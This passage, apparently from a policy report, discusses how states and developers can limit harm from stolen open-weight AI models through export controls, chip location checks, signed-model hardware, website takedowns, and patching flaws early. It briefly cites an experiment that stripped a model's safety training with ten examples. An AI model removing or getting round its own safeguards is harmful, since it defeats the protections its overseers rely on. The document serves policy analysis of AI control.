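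Chips also offer some control over models that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Officials can control the file itself only before publication, when they can still refuse a licence. Afterwards, they have to restrict what a user still needs from someone else, mainly chips, rented computing and expert help, so they can't reach a user who already has all three.

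### Putting the control inside the chip

A more ambitious idea is to make the chips enforce the rules. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues for this on the grounds that safeguards inside a model are too easy to remove. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. If anyone with the weights can do that, rules about the file won't hold for long.

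One simple control is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Malaysia doesn't reply quickly enough, it may have been moved. This check would help against smuggling, but it doesn't show which model the chip is running.

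A chip that recognised stolen models by their hashes would miss altered copies. A chip that ran only models signed by some authority would be more reliable. But then every researcher and company would need permission to run a model on hardware they had bought, and whoever controlled the signatures would have enormous power over them. A compromise would let any chip run anything on a small scale and require approval only for linking large numbers of chips. This would restrict the public service in the table but not the single user.

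Even a well-designed hardware control would come late, because millions of advanced chips without it are already in use and will keep working for years. China is developing its own chips and would be unlikely to add an American lock to them. *The Open Weight Paradox* acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties, and notes that people can now run compressed models on consumer machines. Hardware controls could do little about a model stolen next year, though they might matter a good deal for models stolen in the 2030s.

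### Taking models off websites

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a few websites, the largest of which is Hugging Face. If a stolen model appears there, the company can delete it within minutes of deciding to.

In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from one of the most abusive sections of 4chan. He had uploaded it a few days earlier, and people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. The removal kept the model away from casual users but could not affect those who already had it.

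A case from January 2024 is closer to a stolen export. Someone uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. He jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal. He could treat the leak lightly because the model was no longer Mistral's best. If it had been dangerous, the only chance to limit its spread would have been in those first days, when users were still guessing where it came from.

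A website could act faster if it checked every upload against registered hashes and model fingerprints. But these checks would not affect file-sharing networks, where a determined user would look next.

Removing a model probably matters more at companies that run open models for paying customers. Someone without eight suitable chips depends on these companies to run the model, so a copy of the weights is of little use to him if they refuse. Removal by these companies and limits on chips therefore reinforce each other, at least against people who can't get their own hardware.

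### Fixing what the model could attack

The state can also make a stolen model less dangerous without recovering or disabling any of the stolen copies. If the main worry is that the model finds flaws in software, the developer can use its own copy to find them before the thief does, so that defenders can fix them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models for defence. According to Cody, the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the June shutdown. Each flaw then needs a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it, which can take years for hospital equipment or factory controls. A published fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was.

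Partial success is worth more in fixing flaws than in hunting for copies of a stolen model. If defenders fix nineteen of the twenty flaws the model would have found, its holder can use only one. That may be enough to get into some systems, but many others will be safe from the holder and from anyone else with a similar model.

The June 2026 order worked against this because it also took Mythos away from the defenders. The American organisations on Lutnick's list waited two weeks to get it back, and foreign partners waited longer. A government that expects to withdraw a model in an emergency should decide beforehand which defenders will keep it.

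Biological risks are harder to fix than software flaws, because vaccines take months even when everything goes well. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and monitor sewage for new diseases. These measures would be useful even if no one stole a model, which is a good reason to adopt them before a theft.

### What has to be ready before the file leaves

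Hosted access and locked weights help only if the developer chose them before export. A state can begin the other measures after a leak, but they work much better with some preparation.

| Measure | Needed before the weights leave | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Weights only on servers the developer controls, and identity checks if it wants to cut off only some users | Stop use within hours, except by people with their own copy |
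| Locked weights | Encryption, attested machines and keys that expire | Stop use when the current key expires, unless someone has broken the lock |
| Chip limits | Licensing rules for chips and rented computing, and any controls inside the chips | Restrict large-scale use, but rarely a single user |
| Removal by websites and model hosts | Registered hashes and fingerprints, and a contact who can act at night | Slow the spread among casual and business users |
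| Fixing weaknesses | Tests of what the model can do, and early access for defenders | Reduce the harm from every copy, including ones nobody knows about |

Preparation times vary widely. A developer can register a hash in an afternoon, while a control built into chips has to wait for the next chip design and then for data centres to replace their existing machines. Defenders need the model at least several weeks before anyone else, and developers competing to release first have little reason to wait that long.
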